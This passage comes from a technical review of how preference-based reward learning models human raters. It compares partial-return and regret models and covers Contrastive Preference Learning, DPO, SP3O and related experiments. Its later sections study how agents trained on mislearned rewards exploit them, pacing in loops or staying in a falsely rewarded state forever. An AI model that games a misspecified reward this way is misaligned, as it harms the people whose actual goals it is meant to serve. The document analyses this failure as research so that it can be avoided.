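Knox and colleagues also prove that partial return lacks even this guarantee in three settings, one of which is when raters make no errors. Raters who always choose the higher partial return will rank a winning gamble above the safe option and the safe option above a losing gamble. They give the same ranking if the prize is 11 instead of 9, although the gamble is then the better choice, worth 0.5 on average. The learner therefore can't infer from the rankings which prize is correct or whether to gamble. It can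 if raters follow regret, because they prefer the safe option to the gamble, won or lost, when the prize is 9, and prefer the gamble, won or lost, when it is 11.

Raters' errors can help the partial-return learner, because under the Boltzmann rule their frequency depends on the size of the prize. But a rater would choose the safe option over a gamble that won only about once in 8,100 comparisons with a prize of 9, and once in 60,000 with a prize of 11. To learn from this difference, the learner would need an enormous number of comparisons, and raters whose rarest mistakes follow the rule exactly. Under the regret model, raters choose the safe option 62% of the time with a prize of 9 and 38% of the time with a prize of 11. In ten simulated grids with a gamble that won 1,000 or lost 50, learners using regret reached near-optimal behaviour in all ten and learners using partial return in none,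 with or without errors in the preferences.

Partial return also fails when episodes can end at different times. In the grid where each step has a reward of −1, the agent should reach the goal as quickly as possible. If we add 2 to the reward of every step, each step has a reward of +1, and the agent should avoid the goal forever. The sums for any two segments of equal length rise by the same amount, so the preferences predicted from partial return don't change. The regret model's predictions do change, because moving away from the goal is now optimal.

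The remaining failure occurs with single-step segments, whose partial return is just the immediate reward and so can't show how heavily the person discounts the future. Knox and colleagues point out that the best-known uses of human feedback for language models fall into this class, because they treat a whole response as one step.

### A delivery van and 1,812 preferences

A model with good theoretical properties can still describe people badly. To test this, Knox and colleagues built a game in which a delivery van moves around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination adds 50 to the score and hitting a sheep subtracts 50, and either ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick, a coin adds 1, and a roadblock subtracts 1.

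The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. They told participants the rewards in dollars and asked them to maximise the van's earnings. After driving the van on practice maps and the real one, participants compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, with most segments three moves long. The researchers then dropped 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension quiz and 35 more who had at least once preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

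The researchers compared the models by their loss on preferences that the models had not seen. The loss is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave to the rater's actual choice. It was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 56%, 54% and 50% for the rater's choice, so the advantage of regret is small in absolute terms. It may also be larger here than on ordinary data, because the researchers deliberately included many pairs on which the two models disagree.

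People's preferences didn't exactly match either the regret model or the partial-return model. The researchers fitted a more flexible model to the preferences, with separate weights for the value of the first state, the partial return and the value of the last state. When the weight on partial return is set to 1, the regret model has weights of −1 for the first state and 1 for the last, while the partial-return model has 0 for both. The fitted weights were −0.53 and 0.94, with a loss of 0.55. People gave where the van ended up almost as much weight as the regret model does, but gave what it could have earned from the start only about half as much weight as that model does.

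The researchers then inferred rewards from the preferences and scored the resulting policies on a scale where 0 is random driving and 1 is optimal. With about 180 preferences or more, learners using either model always scored above 0.9, which counted as near-optimal. With 18 to 90 preferences, the regret learner reached that level more often. Simulated raters gave a similar result. On 100 random maps, with each learner receiving preferences that followed its own model, 30 preferences produced near-optimal driving on 83 maps with the regret model and 73 with the partial return model.

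The largest difference appeared in an early batch of 1,437 human preferences, on which the regret learner scored 0.999 and the partial-return learner scored −12.7, far worse than random. In both segments of each pair, the van made the same number of moves before any ending, so the partial-return learner couldn't infer whether moving costs money or earns it. The researchers then added segments that end early, fixing the reward after the end at zero. This fixed the partial-return learner's problem, and removing only those segments returned its score to −12.7. The failure was therefore mainly due to the undetermined constant, which an engineer can supply, rather than to a mistaken view of how people judge. Supplying it requires assuming that raters see no value in leftover time, which would be false if a van that finishes early can make another delivery.

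When simulated raters followed one model and the learner assumed the other, wrongly assuming regret led to worse driving than wrongly assuming partial return. This weakness of the regret model matters because real raters follow neither model exactly.

All the human evidence in this study comes from one small map with no random events, and the researchers had just taught the raters the rewards. The study therefore tests how people turn known rewards into preferences. It can't show how well either model recovers wishes people already had.

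### A library of policies

A learner that uses regret needs V* and Q* for every candidate reward, so it faces the same planning problem as inverse reinforcement learning. Knox and colleagues reduce the computation by planning in advance. They assume the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of brick cells crossed or sheep hit, with only the weights unknown. Their method has four steps.

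1. Before using any preferences, the learner draws random sets of weights and computes an optimal policy for each. These policies form its library. For the delivery map it continued until 300 draws in a row had produced nothing new, which gave 70 sets of weights with different policies.
2. For each stored policy, the learner computes successor features, which are the expected future totals of each feature from a given state, or from a given state and first action.
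3. For a candidate reward, it multiplies these totals by the candidate weights to get the value of every stored policy. It uses the best of these values in place of V*, and does the same for Q*.
4. It subtracts to get the regrets, computes the likelihood of the preferences, adjusts the weights to raise it, and returns to step 3.

Suppose two stored policies reach the goal from the same cell, one by crossing five ordinary cells and the other by crossing three brick cells. With the true weights they are worth 50 − 5 = 45 and 50 − 6 = 44, so the learner estimates V* as 45. If the next candidate reward penalises each brick cell by only 1, the second policy is worth 47, and the estimate rises to 47 without any new planning. In practice the learner uses an average weighted heavily toward the best policy, because a strict maximum is awkward for gradient-based fitting.

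Each value in the library is achieved by some policy, so the estimates of V* and Q* can be too low but not too high. Regret is V* minus Q*, so its estimate can be wrong in either direction. Suppose the library holds a single policy, which acts badly in one state and well everywhere else. In that state, its bad action leads to a total of 7, so the learner estimates V* at 7. To estimate Q* for the good action, the learner assumes that the agent takes that action and then follows the stored policy, for a total of 10. The estimated regret of the good action is 7 − 10 = −3, although regret can't be negative by definition. The true V* is 10, so the true regret is 0.

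This error is harmless if a rater compares the good and bad actions in that state. The good action has an estimated regret of −3 and a true regret of 0, and the bad action has an estimated regret of 0 and a true regret of 3, so both differences are 3. The error does harm when a rater compares the good action with an optimal action in another state. Both have zero true regret, so raters should split evenly, but the learner expects 95% to choose the good action. The learner can fit the even split by lowering the reward for whatever the good action leads to, until that action seems no better than the bad one.

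Using the largest estimated Q* in each state as the estimate of V* would rule out negative regrets. But if an optimal action led to a state that no stored policy handles well, the learner would still underestimate the value of that state, and so assign the action a positive regret when its true regret is zero.

These errors didn't prevent good results on the delivery map, even though Knox and colleagues removed every policy that was optimal for the true reward from the library. But the map had only 100 cells and the reward only six features. The loss also rose and fell in cycles during fitting, so the researchers kept the best weights from the whole run rather than the last ones. For larger tasks, they suggest adding new policies to the library as the estimated reward changes. Later methods replace the advantages with policy probabilities and need no library.

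### Raters who don't know the best option

Assmus and colleagues object that a rater may not know the optimal policy, in which case they can't meaningfully estimate regret. A chess novice, for example, may see a winning queen sacrifice as a blunder and prefer the game with the quiet move. A learner with a strong chess engine calculates that the sacrifice has zero regret, so to explain the preference it has to infer that the novice cares about something other than winning.

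Knox and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and designed the delivery game to make it less likely to hold. Bad driving is easy to recognise, but from most cells the best route is hard to work out. Regret still predicted the preferences better, which partly answers the objection, at least for tasks where a rough sense of the best route is enough. The low weight on the first state may reflect the same difficulty, since judging what the van could have earned means imagining routes it didn't take.

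Other models relax the assumption by using the policy that produced the behaviour. Suppose a driver takes the correct turn but navigates poorly and will probably get lost later. The best possible result from the junction is 10, and this driver can expect 6. The model from Knox and colleagues gives the turn no regret, because it was the right choice. The model from Assmus and colleagues values the future after the turn at 6, the result expected under the policy that the rater is watching. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* subtracts this 6 from the best possible 10, which gives a regret of 4. Cho and colleagues (2025) defend a similar measure in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*. They argue that a learner that treats all recorded behaviour as optimal will attribute to the environment differences that are due to the policy, such as this driver's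 habit of getting lost.

A rater still has to know the best possible result to subtract from it, so the objection remains. The model from Assmus and colleagues avoids the optimal policy, but it requires raters to predict a policy's future from a short clip. The delivery study can't show which account is better, because its segments were arbitrary sequences of moves that didn't come from a consistent driver. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) introduced the bootstrapped return model for raters with false beliefs.

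### Leading people to follow the model

A mismatch between raters and a model can also shrink if the raters change. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to groups and tried to lead some toward partial return and others toward regret. A control group received no such guidance. Most of the experiments used the delivery game.

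In one experiment, the screen displayed either each segment's partial return, labelled "score", or its regret, labelled "opportunity cost", without telling people to use it. In another, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practised with feedback before comparing segments. In a third, people had the same training but then moved to a new game about a spaceship, with different rewards. The simplest experiment changed only the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

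The table shows how often people chose the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers were leading toward that model.

| Method | People per group | Agreement with partial return | Agreement with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
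| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changing the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, people's preferences matched regret more often than partial return. This supports the earlier study with new participants and a second game, although the groups were small and the researchers had again taught participants the rewards.

In the display experiment, showing people the regret raised their agreement with it by 20 percentage points, which suggests that some of the earlier disagreement came from not knowing the values. But showing partial return raised agreement with partial return even more, although people can easily add it up from the clip. The displayed number therefore seems to direct people's attention as well as inform them. The display also requires the true reward, so nobody could use it where the reward is unknown.

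Training avoids that requirement, but training in regret didn't carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, people trained in regret averaged 2.4 and people trained in partial return averaged 1.2. The regret group also rated its skill at the calculation lower, at 4.6 against 6.0. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention that the control group already agreed with regret 73% of the time, which may have left less room for improvement.

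The researchers describe all of this as changing how people express their wishes, not the wishes themselves. In these games that is almost guaranteed, because the researchers set the rewards. Outside these games, a rater who learns to answer by a formula may report what the formula favours even when they disagree with it. People in the same-game training showed some sign of this. They rated how often they agreed with the rule they had learned, from 1 (never) to 7 (always), and the average was 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret.

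Guidance usually improved the inferred rewards too, but after training in partial return on the delivery map, the learner often failed to drive near-optimally. The segments came from random moves, and too few pairs included a segment that reached the destination early, so the reward's constant was again poorly determined. Adding 50 simulated comparisons that included such a segment made good driving much more common.

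A last experiment added tunnels that move the van to another tunnel at random, so a good decision could end badly. The two regret formulas differ in this setting. The control group's choices agreed about equally often with the formula that includes luck (67.8%) and the one that removes it (65.9%). Asking which path "reflects better decision-making" was meant to increase agreement with the formula that removes luck, but agreement fell to 61.2%. With ten people per group, that drop could be due to chance.

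## Can a method avoid estimating values altogether?

Knox and colleagues' learner has to approximate V* and Q* again for every candidate reward. A learner can skip this step by fitting a policy instead of a reward, because in the softened model from inverse reinforcement learning, the action probabilities determine the advantages. This saves a lot of computation, but it still relies on someone, usually the rater, having estimated the values correctly.

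### Probabilities in place of advantages

With an entropy bonus, the optimal policy takes action a in state s with probability exp[Q*(s, a) − V*(s)]. The exponent is the optimal advantage. If the bonus has a weight of α (so far 1), taking logarithms gives

A*(s, a) = α × ln π*(a | s)

where π*(a | s) is the probability that the optimal policy takes a in s. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, substitute this into the regret model. The score of a segment becomes

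score = sum over the steps of γ^t × α × ln π(a | s)

where t counts the steps, and raters choose between segments by the Boltzmann rule as before. The learner adjusts a policy network π to make the observed choices as likely as possible. It computes no rewards, V* or Q*, and needs no transition model.

Suppose α is 1 and raters compare two actions from the same state. The policy gives the first a probability of 0.6 and the second 0.2. Their scores are −0.51 and −1.61, so the model predicts that 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 75% of raters will prefer the first action. Without discounting, the probabilities of the actions in a longer segment multiply. If the next action has probability 0.1 in the first segment and 0.6 in the second, the products are 0.06 and 0.12, and the prediction falls to 33%.

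If a network outputs advantages directly, most of its possible outputs aren't the optimal advantages of any reward function. In the softened model with α = 1, the exponentials of the advantages in each state are probabilities, so they must sum to 1. If a network gives two actions an advantage of 0 each, the exponentials sum to 2, so no reward function could produce those advantages. Enforcing this constraint is impractical for a large network with continuous actions, such as the force on a robot's joints. A policy network satisfies it automatically because its outputs are already probabilities.

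Conversely, any policy gives the optimal advantages of some reward. One such reward is ln π(a | s), as in the bottom row of the bus table. Even a half-trained network is therefore consistent with some reward, though not necessarily the person's. However, Hejna and colleagues prove that with unlimited preferences generated by the feedback model, the learner recovers the person's optimal policy.

Softening the advantages also changes what the model predicts. Suppose one segment passes through five states with two equally good actions each, and another passes through five states with only one possible action. Both segments have zero regret, so Knox and colleagues' regret model predicts an even split. In the softened model with α = 1, each tie lowers the first segment's total advantage by ln 2, and the model predicts that 97% of raters prefer the segment with no choices. With α = 0.1, the figure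 is 59%. A small α therefore keeps the predictions closer to those of the regret model.

Hejna and colleagues tested the method on six tasks from MetaWorld, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. When the data included few comparisons per segment, it beat the alternatives on five of the six. Training from camera images took 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for a method that first learns a reward and then trains a policy on it. The policy network had 2.1 million parameters, while the other method's networks had 9.6 million in total. However, the raters were simulated and followed estimated regret, as the method assumes raters do.

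The results with real raters were mixed. On one dataset of a simulated hopping robot, the method scored 109 compared with 89 for the reward-based method, but on one of a walking robot it scored 48 compared with 72. Hejna and colleagues suggest that the single person who rated the walking robot followed rules planned in advance. Each dataset had only 100 or 500 human comparisons, so the researchers first trained a network to predict them and used its predictions to label many more pairs.

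### Language models and a common starting point

Language model developers usually start from a reference model and penalise the new model for moving away from it. When this penalty replaces the entropy bonus, the advantage becomes β × ln[π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)], where β is the penalty's weight. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and others introduced in 2023, fits this quantity to preferences between two responses to the same prompt.

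The predicted preference depends on how much training has changed each response's probability relative to the reference model. Suppose β is 1 and the new model gives two responses probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2. If the reference model gave each 0.2, the ratios are 3 and 1, and the predicted preference is again 75%. If it gave them 0.3 and 0.1, both probabilities have doubled, so the prediction is 50%.

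The original derivation of DPO treats a whole response as the only action in an episode. Hejna and colleagues show that DPO is a special case of their method, in which each segment has one step and both segments start from the same state. They also extend the ratio to longer segments, and *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on that version.

In practice a language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, therefore derive DPO again with each token as an action and the text so far as the state. For a single token,

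β × ln[π/π_ref] = reward + V*(text with the token) − V*(text before it)

This is the reward after potential shaping, with V* as the potential. Suppose a response has two tokens and earns a reward of 2.5 only once it is finished. If V* is 2 at the prompt and 3 after the first token, the first token scores 3 − 2 = 1 and the second scores 2.5 − 3 = −0.5. Their sum is 0.5, the total reward minus the value of the prompt. The value after the first token cancels in the sum, and the value of the prompt cancels when the two responses being compared answer the same prompt.

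Partial return and regret therefore make the same predictions about complete responses to one prompt. DPO works the same way whichever of them raters follow, so its success is not evidence for either. The values no longer cancel if raters compare unfinished responses or responses to different prompts.

Rafailov and colleagues also show that a language model's outputs for each token, before conversion to probabilities, are optimal action values for some reward. This is true of every language model, including an untrained one, so it isn't evidence about whether people hold that reward.

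### Removing the reward but keeping the values

A few months before the robot-arm experiments, *Inverse Preference Learning* (Hejna and Sadigh, 2023) had removed a different part of the calculation, the reward network. The method keeps the partial-return model but represents Q with a network and computes each reward by subtracting the discounted value of the next state from Q, as Bajgar and colleagues do. The learner adds up these rewards over each segment to predict preferences and adjusts Q so that the predictions better match the real preferences. It then updates V with a standard reinforcement-learning step and repeats. The learner therefore still estimates values, and V has to be close to optimal for the computed rewards to be valid.

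The method also has to fix a constant that can be added to every reward without changing the preferences between segments of equal length. With γ = 0.9 and an episode that never ends, adding 1 to every reward adds 10 to every action value, so without a further constraint the rewards can keep rising, and Q with them. Hejna and Sadigh add a penalty on large rewards, which makes the solution unique. Whether an ordinary step has a positive or negative reward then depends on the penalty rather than on the raters.

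In tests on simulated robots, the method performed about as well as more complex methods that use transformer networks to model rewards, and its results varied less between runs.

### Who was acting

Hejna and colleagues' score, like the regret model it comes from, ignores whether the driver who takes the correct turn will get lost later. *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* subtracts the expected cost of getting lost, and proves that the learner can calculate this cost from probabilities alone. With Q^μ for the action value under the policy that was actually acting,

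Q*(s, a) − Q^μ(s, a) = α × (expected discounted sum of divergences at later states)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the acting policy matches the optimal one and grows the more they differ. Suppose at a later junction the optimal policy turns left 80% of the time, while the driver picks left or right with equal probability. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.22. With α = 1 and no discounting, ten such junctions add up to 2.2.

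The learner needs to know which policy produced each segment (the "label" in the title). An exact calculation would also require simulating that policy forward from every recorded step. The researchers instead use the rest of the recorded segment as a single sample of what the policy does next. When the policy is unknown, they treat it as always taking the recorded actions. The divergence then reduces to minus the average log-probability of the later actions, so the method becomes a version of Hejna and colleagues' score that gives later actions more weight.

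The researchers also used MetaWorld with simulated raters who judge by regret. Some datasets came from a policy that succeeds about half the time, and others also included data from a policy that succeeds 20% of the time. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over the six tasks.

| Data | Imitate preferred segments | Learn a reward, then a policy | Contrastive Preference Learning | Policy-labelled learning |
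|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy, many comparisons | 58 | 63 | 51 | 68 |
| One policy, few comparisons | 55 | 69 | 51 | 72 |
| Mixed policies, many comparisons | 43 | 52 | 34 | 57 |
| Mixed policies, few comparisons | 44 | 58 | 40 | 66 |

The method with policy labels beats the method that lacks them by 17 to 26 points. Its advantage over learning a reward first is only 3 to 8 points, and much of that comes from a single task, picking objects out of a bin. The labelled method came first in 14 of the 24 combinations of task and dataset, and it uses about 6% as many parameters as the reward-based method.

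Contrastive Preference Learning did worse here than simple imitation of the preferred segments, although it had done well in the paper that introduced it. The researchers skipped a step that Hejna and colleagues had used to make the simulated ratings more accurate, and say that their labels may be noisier as a result. This noise may explain part of the method's poor performance. In a separate test, treating the acting policy as deterministic reduced performance only a little when the data came from one policy, but a lot when they came from several.

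*A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* applies the same idea to text with a method called RePO. RePO adds the divergence term to DPO's score, on the grounds that DPO treats every response as if the model in training had written it. On AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo judges responses, RePO's length-corrected win rate was 36.6% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 23.9% for DPO. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the rates were 55.1% for RePO and 32.9% for DPO.

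Those gains are large, but they don't show that raters judge by regret. KTO, a method that learns from ratings of single responses and has no divergence term, reached 34.7% with the smaller model and beat RePO with both models on another test, Arena-Hard. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the larger model scored 61.2% before training, 56.7% after DPO, 65.5% after RePO and 67.4% after KTO. The preferences in the mathematics data came from checking answers, so they don't reflect how raters judge.

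The researchers also argue that RePO favours complete solutions by design, while DPO has to learn to do so. They cut the endings off correct solutions and trained on 30,000 pairs in which the complete version was preferred. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised DPO's score with the smaller model from 72.6% to 77.7% and left RePO's near 80%. But DPO scored 77.3% in the main comparison without the extra pairs, so the 5.1-point gain is barely larger than the 4.7-point gap between DPO's two scores without them.

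### Leaving the forecast to the rater

SP3O, from Assmus and colleagues, accounts for future rewards without having the learner estimate them. Raters score a segment by adding its rewards to their own forecast of the rewards the policy they are watching will collect afterward, which puts the score between partial return and regret.

The learner calculates the difference between two segments' scores from the raters' answers. If 75% of raters prefer one segment, its score is higher by ln 3, or about 1.10. The learner then makes the actions in that segment more likely, in proportion to the difference, with a limit on how much the policy can change at once, and collects new ratings. Assmus and colleagues prove that if the forecasts are accurate and the rated behaviour comes from the current policy, these updates point on average in the same direction as updates based on whole episodes.

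Longer segments reduce the effect of errors in the forecast. With γ = 0.99, an error keeps 96% of its size when the segment has 5 steps and 61% when it has 50. But in the same viewing time, raters see a tenth as many of the longer segments, so the bound on random error grows by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. In simulations with a running robot, the best length increased with the number of steps that raters could watch, which fits this trade-off.

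The main experiments used three simulated robots to compare SP3O with three methods that use ratings of whole episodes. In the longest episodes, at least one of the three segment lengths tried for SP3O outperformed all the other methods on each robot. Choosing the best length after seeing the results somewhat overstates SP3O's advantage, but that advantage also grew as episodes got longer, which is consistent with the theory.

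These experiments don't test whether people forecast well enough, because the simulated raters' "forecast" was the reward the robot actually went on to earn. Each pair also received 50 answers. With 1,000-step episodes and 50-step segments, matching the other methods' viewing time requires 900 pairs per update, or 4.5 million answers over 100 updates. Assmus and colleagues accept that the method suits only settings where feedback is easy to get, and suggest AI raters or a trained preference predictor as substitutes for human raters.

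They also used SP3O to make the language model GPT-J less toxic. SP3O did better than an online version of DPO and about as well as P3O, another method without a reward model. In this experiment, a program compared the toxicity of individual sentences without forecasting the rest of the text, so the result doesn't test the new part of the rater model.

### False beliefs, missing data and new environments

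A learner that fits only a policy copies the raters' mistakes about the world. At the junction with the coin, suppose the path always works and R is 2, so the softened optimal policy takes the path 73% of the time. If the raters believe the rumour that the path floods half the time, they value it at 1, the same as the coin. Their preferences then split evenly, and Hejna and colleagues' learner will take the path only half the time. Giving this learner information about the rumour wouldn't help, because its policy doesn't represent the reward and the map separately. A learner with an explicit reward and a map could use that information to infer that R is 2 and then plan with the correct map.

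Hejna and colleagues point out that the learner also has to know how heavily the raters discount the future. The discount factor appears in every segment's score, and people would find it hard to report.

Preferences also don't determine the policy where there are no comparisons. Hejna and colleagues give the example of a state with three actions, where raters have compared only the first two and preferred each equally often. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 fit these data perfectly, but so do 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The second policy usually takes the action nobody has rated. Both sets sum to 1, so both satisfy the consistency condition.

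To fix this, they multiply the score of the rejected segment by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the loss on each comparison is 0.88 for the first policy and 1.43 for the second, so the learner now chooses the first. This favours actions that appear in the data. It is a sensible precaution for a robot that could break something, but it assumes that unfamiliar actions are bad, which the raters did not say.

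The hardest limit to get around appears when the environment changes and the learner needs the person's reward. A policy determines the reward only up to potential shaping, so the learner would need an anchor and a transition model to recover it, as in the bus example. A method that learns a policy directly can do without both only if the reward is never needed.

Suppose the path at the junction really floods half the time, R is 4, and the learner correctly takes the path 73% of the time. If the council then fixes the drainage, the path is worth 4 instead of 2, and the learner should take it 95% of the time. But the learner still takes it 73% of the time, because it can't work out the new value without R. It would need new comparisons from people who know about the repair.

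Some of what is learned from preferences can be reused on new tasks without a learned reward. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* starts with raters who want different things but agree on what is unsafe. It learns a range of skills from their preferences, using Contrastive Preference Learning among other methods, and then trains a second policy to combine the skills for a new task. Because every skill already respects the shared safety limits, this caused far fewer safety violations in simulation than training on the new task's reward alone. The skills carry those limits over to new goals only while actions have the same effects as before, so on a newly slippery floor they would still brake as if it were dry.

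## What happens when an advantage or a value is used as a reward?

Most systems that learn from preferences still fit a reward function with the partial-return formula and then train a policy to maximise it. If raters look ahead when they judge, the fitted numbers aren't rewards, because they already include part of the future. The consequences depend on whether those numbers are advantages or values. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) find that using advantages as rewards does little damage if engineers guard against one side effect. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) study values in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, and prove that mixing even a little value into a reward can lead to the worst behaviour possible. People's comparisons often don't determine which of the two a learner has found.

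### Why the exact advantage is harmless

The partial-return formula adds up r over a segment's steps, and the regret formula is identical except that it adds up A* instead. So if raters judge by regret, a learner that fits one number to each state and action will learn an estimate of A*, even if its designer calls the result a reward.

In the grid where every step has a reward of −1 until the agent reaches the goal, a step toward the goal has an advantage of 0. A step away has an advantage of −2, because the agent wastes that step and needs another to undo it. If a planner uses these advantages as rewards, a step toward the goal has no penalty and a step away has a penalty of 2, so the planner still takes the agent straight to the goal.

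Knox and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If the highest available reward in every state is 0, an agent can't earn a total reward above 0, and it earns exactly 0 by taking the best action each time. The optimal value of every state is then 0, so each action's optimal value equals its immediate reward. The highest advantage in any state is 0, so the policies that maximise total advantage are the ones that were optimal for the true reward. The discount factor doesn't change this, because it only scales the value of future states, which is 0.

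Using A* as a reward is the same as potential shaping with V* as the potential. Ng, Harada and Russell had singled out that potential in 1999 because it leaves a learner little to work out. Knox and colleagues tested this on 100 random grids with Q-learning, a standard method that improves its action values by trial and error. Q-learning needed less experience with A*, or with an estimate of A* fitted to 100,000 simulated preferences, than with the true reward. In the later conference version, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) added that simply taking the action with the largest estimated advantage did better still, so a learner with a good estimate of A* doesn't need the reinforcement-learning step.

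### How errors turn into loops

The maximum of A* over actions is exactly 0 in every state, but the maximum of an estimate rarely is. This doesn't affect a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate in each state, but a planner that uses these estimates as rewards adds them up over time, and small errors can accumulate without limit if the agent can return to where it started.

In the grid, one step toward the goal and one step back form a loop. The exact advantages of these steps are 0 and −2, which add up to −2, the true reward for the two steps. Without discounting or chance events, exact advantages always add up to a loop's true reward because the shaping terms cancel around the loop.

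If the learner's estimates are all too high by 1.5, an error that preferences between segments of equal length can't reveal, the step toward the goal counts as 1.5 and the step back as −0.5, so the round trip earns 1. A planner will then pace back and forth forever, while a learner that picks the step with the larger estimate still heads for the goal. Estimates that are too low can make every step's reward negative. In a task where the agent should keep going, such as balancing a pole, the planner will then end the episode as soon as it can.

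Knox and colleagues therefore predicted that a planner would err toward avoiding the end of the task if the highest total for any loop was positive, and toward seeking it if that total was negative. They tested this on 90 grids of at most ten cells. The best policy ends the episode in 60 of the grids and goes on forever in the other 30. The learner received 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated preferences between segments of one or two steps, with or without rater errors, which gave 1,080 runs. In each run, they compared planning with the estimates as rewards against picking the action with the largest estimate.

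The two approaches performed equally well in 1,005 runs. Of the 75 runs with a difference, 73 matched the prediction, and in the other two both approaches were close to optimal. This is good evidence for the mechanism, although Knox and colleagues seem to have formed the hypothesis by studying the same 90 grids. It is weaker evidence of how often the problem would arise in larger tasks. Knox and colleagues don't know what makes the best loop positive or negative in a given case, so an engineer can't predict the bias before fitting the estimates.

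The remedy, as in the delivery-van study, is to include segments that continue past the end of the episode, where the agent stays put and receives 0 reward. A rater who judges by regret finds no fault with an agent that waits after finishing, so these comparisons pull the best advantage in every other state toward 0. In 30 random grids, planning with the estimates went badly without such segments and much better with them. With more preferences, the best advantages moved closer to 0 but never reached it.

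An engineer could instead subtract the largest estimate in each state from all the estimates for that state. In the 90 small grids, this removed every difference between the two approaches, as expected from the proof. Knox and colleagues advise against it because the subtraction could change the optimal policy if raters judge by partial return. They also suggest the problem may partly explain why researchers, including Christiano and colleagues, often give every episode the same length. In the 2024 version, they conclude that mistaking advantage for reward works in tasks of variable length only when the data include segments that continue past the end. Even then, an arbitrary bias for or against ending often remains.

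Researchers had found similar loops before. Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, found that people who train an agent by hand tend to give more positive than negative rewards. This creates "positive circuits" that an agent can repeat to collect more reward, and in tasks with a goal, the agent had to discount future rewards heavily to avoid them. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, found in two experiments with a virtual animal that people use rewards and punishments to comment on actions, rather than as quantities for the animal to maximise.

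Learning from demonstrations has the same weakness. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, studied methods that reward an agent for behaviour that a classifier can't tell apart from an expert's. One common reward formula is never negative, so it encourages the agent to stay in the episode. In their example, the expert takes two steps to a goal, and the classifier assigns rewards of 0.3 and 0.477 to those steps. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, copying the expert earns a return of 0.77. Taking the first step, going back, and then taking both steps to the goal earns 1.06, although the backward step earns about 0. Another common formula is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early.

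Kostrikov and colleagues learn a reward for the state after an episode ends from the demonstrations, whereas Knox and colleagues fix it at 0. *DERAIL* (2020) tests for the problem with two small tasks in which an agent can either keep moving between two states or end the episode. Every step earns 1 in one task and −1 in the other, so a method with a built-in bias toward continuing or ending the episode does well on one and badly on the other.

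### When a reward contains some value

Marklund and colleagues study a different error, in which the learner credits a state for what usually follows it. In their three-state example, the agent normally waits in a common state with reward 0. If it chooses to move, it has a small chance at each step of reaching an intermediate state with reward −1. From there it can stay or move on to a goal state with reward M, after which it returns to the common state. The person wants the highest possible average reward per step.

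Let M be 20 and the chance of leaving the common state be 1% per step. An agent that always moves spends an average of 100 steps in the common state, one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It gets 20 − 1 = 19 per cycle, or 19/102 ≈ 0.19 per step, which is the best possible average. The worst is −1 per step, which the agent gets by reaching the intermediate state and staying there.

Suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the intermediate state 1 instead of −1. This seems a reasonable amount of credit, since the agent must pass through this state to reach the goal and 1 is small compared with 20. Under this reward, the full cycle earns 21/102, or about 0.21 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. A planner using this reward will stay there forever and earn a true average of −1 per step.

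The same error does no harm if the agent leaves the common state more easily. If its chance of leaving is 1/15 per step, a cycle takes 17 steps on average, so it appears to earn 21/17, or about 1.24, per step, which is more than 1.

| Chance of leaving the common state | Policy | True average | Average under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Full cycle | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| 1% | Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |
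| 1/15 | Full cycle | 1.12 | 1.24 |
| 1/15 | Stay in the intermediate state | −1 | 1 |

With these rewards, the change happens at a chance of 1/19. Below that, the planner stays in the intermediate state.

To describe such errors in general, Marklund and colleagues define a mixed reward, up to a change of scale and an added constant, as

(1 − β) × r + β × V*

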